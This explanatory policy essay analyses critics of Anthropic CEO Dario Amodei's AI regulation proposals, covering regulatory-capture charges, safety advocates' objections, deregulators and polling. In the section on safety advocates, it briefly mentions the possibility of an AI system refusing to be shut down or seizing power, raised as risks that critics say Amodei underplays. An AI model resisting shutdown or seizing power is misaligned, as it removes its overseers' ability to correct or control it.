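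Baker's most damaging claim was that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this from people he trusted, not from Amodei. Anthropic's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense", while Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed it. Without a recording or a named witness, the claim is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants.

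Writing from the left, The New Republic's climate reporter compares Amodei and Altman to oil companies that announced support for climate action once governments seemed likely to act. Many of those companies backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against real laws. The reporter supports strict regulation of AI but sees the two men as executives protecting their future earnings. The comparison usefully suggests judging a company by whether it supports rules that can pass. Anthropic backed three state laws that passed, which counts in its favour, although none of them allowed a state to stop a model.

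### How to tell capture from concern

Amodei's motives may be mixed. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans increased their sales. A single company could have both kinds of motive. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, its proposed rules could harm competition, help against a pandemic, or do both. The most important evidence is therefore what the rules do and which ones Anthropic fights for.

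If a law passed, economists could check whether companies kept their revenue or research spending just under the thresholds. An unusual number of companies at $480 million and very few at $520 million would suggest that the rules discouraged growth. Economists could also count how many new developers exceeded the thresholds each year, though rising training costs would reduce that number even without the law.

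Investors may provide an earlier sign, because Anthropic's shares have traded since November. On a day when a strict bill suddenly became more likely to pass, researchers could calculate

unexpected return = actual return − return predicted from the wider market

If Anthropic's shares rose more than predicted and those of other AI developers did not, that would suggest investors thought the bill gave Anthropic an advantage. A fall would suggest they expected the costs to outweigh any advantage. Researchers would need to study several days with news about the bill, since other news also moves prices, and even a clear result would show only what investors believed.

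Anthropic's choices in negotiations are the best guide to its motives. Random assignment of evaluators, for instance, would keep it from benefiting from a friendly relationship with one of them. The draft bill it circulated in October omitted both random assignment and licensing. The omissions support the suspicion of self-interest, but this looks more like a wish for light regulation than an attempt to shut out competitors, because weak rules would help every large developer. The stricter proposals Amodei made in November, after the company had gone public, are harder to explain as regulatory capture.

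### Safety advocates who wanted more

People who fear that AI could escape human control generally found the June proposals too mild. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Amodei of soft-pedalling. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he complained that the essay had five big sections but only "one throwaway line" on loss of control.

Soares is roughly right about the phrase, but Amodei does address the subject. He mentions autonomous misbehaviour that could threaten humanity, expects "serious AI autonomy risks", and warns that stricter rules may be needed soon. Still, he discusses drug trials at much greater length than the possibility that an AI system might refuse to be shut down. A reader new to the subject could easily conclude that hackers and unemployment were the main worries.

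Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, objects to the whole approach in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. Amadori argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. In Amadori's view, a coalition of democracies that tried to stay ahead would still be in a race, so its members would cut corners on safety. A country that was losing might also attack before the coalition gained a decisive advantage.

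A commenter asked what Amodei had missed apart from the danger of models that companies use only internally. Amadori replied that this was already a serious omission. The framework does cover some internal models, but it would not let the government stop a company from training one.

The argument about a race is also a serious objection to Amodei's chip policy. He answers that China cannot be trusted to hold back. In the ABC News interview, he said he did not trust China "at all", and imagined it using a model like Mythos to attack the United States or help Russia in Ukraine. But he also said that countries should "at least try" to agree on a pause, if every important developer joined and others could verify it. Amadori's plan needs the same verification, so distrust of China is a problem for both.

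Mowshowitz thought the policies would all be useful, but called the essay a step back in honesty about the biggest dangers. He argues that Amodei predicts AI that outperforms people at almost everything, then proposes job-matching services and tax credits suited to a much more ordinary technology. The section on civil liberties addresses people who use AI to seize power, but not AI systems that might seize it themselves. Mowshowitz would also add a general category to the four named risks, since nobody knows what the next danger will be. That would close a gap in the law but give officials more room to punish a company they disliked.

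### Opponents of regulation and the White House

Sacks called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same limits. According to Sacks, Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his critics believe it is "too powerful to centralize". That overstates Amodei's position, since he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models.

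The complaint about queues applies better to a licensing system than to Anthropic's framework, which would let a company release a model without waiting for anyone. It does apply to what the government was already doing without a law. Kahn replies on China that the country already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Those rules are much easier to follow than a test for biological risks, so they are weak evidence that China would accept mandatory safety testing. The concern about centralisation is more serious, because an agency that can block models has power over everyone who wants to use them. Amodei's safeguards are meant to limit that power, but it would still be concentrated in Washington.

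Some opponents of regulation and some safety advocates made the same criticism, that AI companies' actions do not match their warnings. In June, Sacks endorsed an article by the writer Cal Newport, who argued that AI leaders who really believed their warnings would stop building the technology. Soares draws the opposite conclusion and wants the companies to act on their warnings. Mowshowitz insists that the warnings are sincere. Amodei's defence is that a company at the frontier can influence the rules and that others would build powerful AI anyway. If that is true, it rebuts Newport's argument, but it would also justify almost any company in continuing to build it.

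The White House had no settled position on whether the government should have the power to block models. According to Axios, it publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", while officials admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was no longer possible. When the government forced Fable 5 off the market in June, some people said Anthropic had got what it asked for.

That is unfair to Amodei, who had asked for outside evidence and protection from arbitrary decisions. Officials reportedly told WIRED that Anthropic could release Fable 5 again only if nobody could get around its safeguards, a standard that security experts called impossible. Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic had told the government about its plans and received approval before the release. If so, officials forced the company to withdraw a model they had already accepted.

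Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, blames some of the hostility on Anthropic's political choices, noting that it hired leading architects of President Biden's AI policy just as Trump took office. But he thinks it would be irresponsible to ask AI executives to keep quiet about dangers they believe in. His criticism may explain why the administration distrusted Anthropic, though it is irrelevant to whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

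### Public opinion

Amodei writes that testing before release, help for displaced workers and chip controls have "a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum", but he cites no survey. A spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, supports him on safety rules in general. Respondents had to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

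About 80% preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans, a small gap for a question about regulation. Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety, allowing more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

These answers fit Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluators better than OpenAI's proposal for a government centre. They are weaker evidence of support for a government power to block models, because the main question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and did not cover whether officials should be able to take a product off the market. It was also asked a year before Mythos and the withdrawal of Fable 5. A fairer test of Amodei's claim would be to ask people whether the government should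 be able to stop a model that independent testers consider dangerous, and then ask again after mentioning that officials might misuse the power or that people might lose a service they rely on.

Baker blames Amodei's warnings for the public's hostility to AI and to new data centres. In his reply, reported by Kahn, Amodei called the hostility "a crisis of trust" that no advertising campaign could fix. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, such as cures for cancer.
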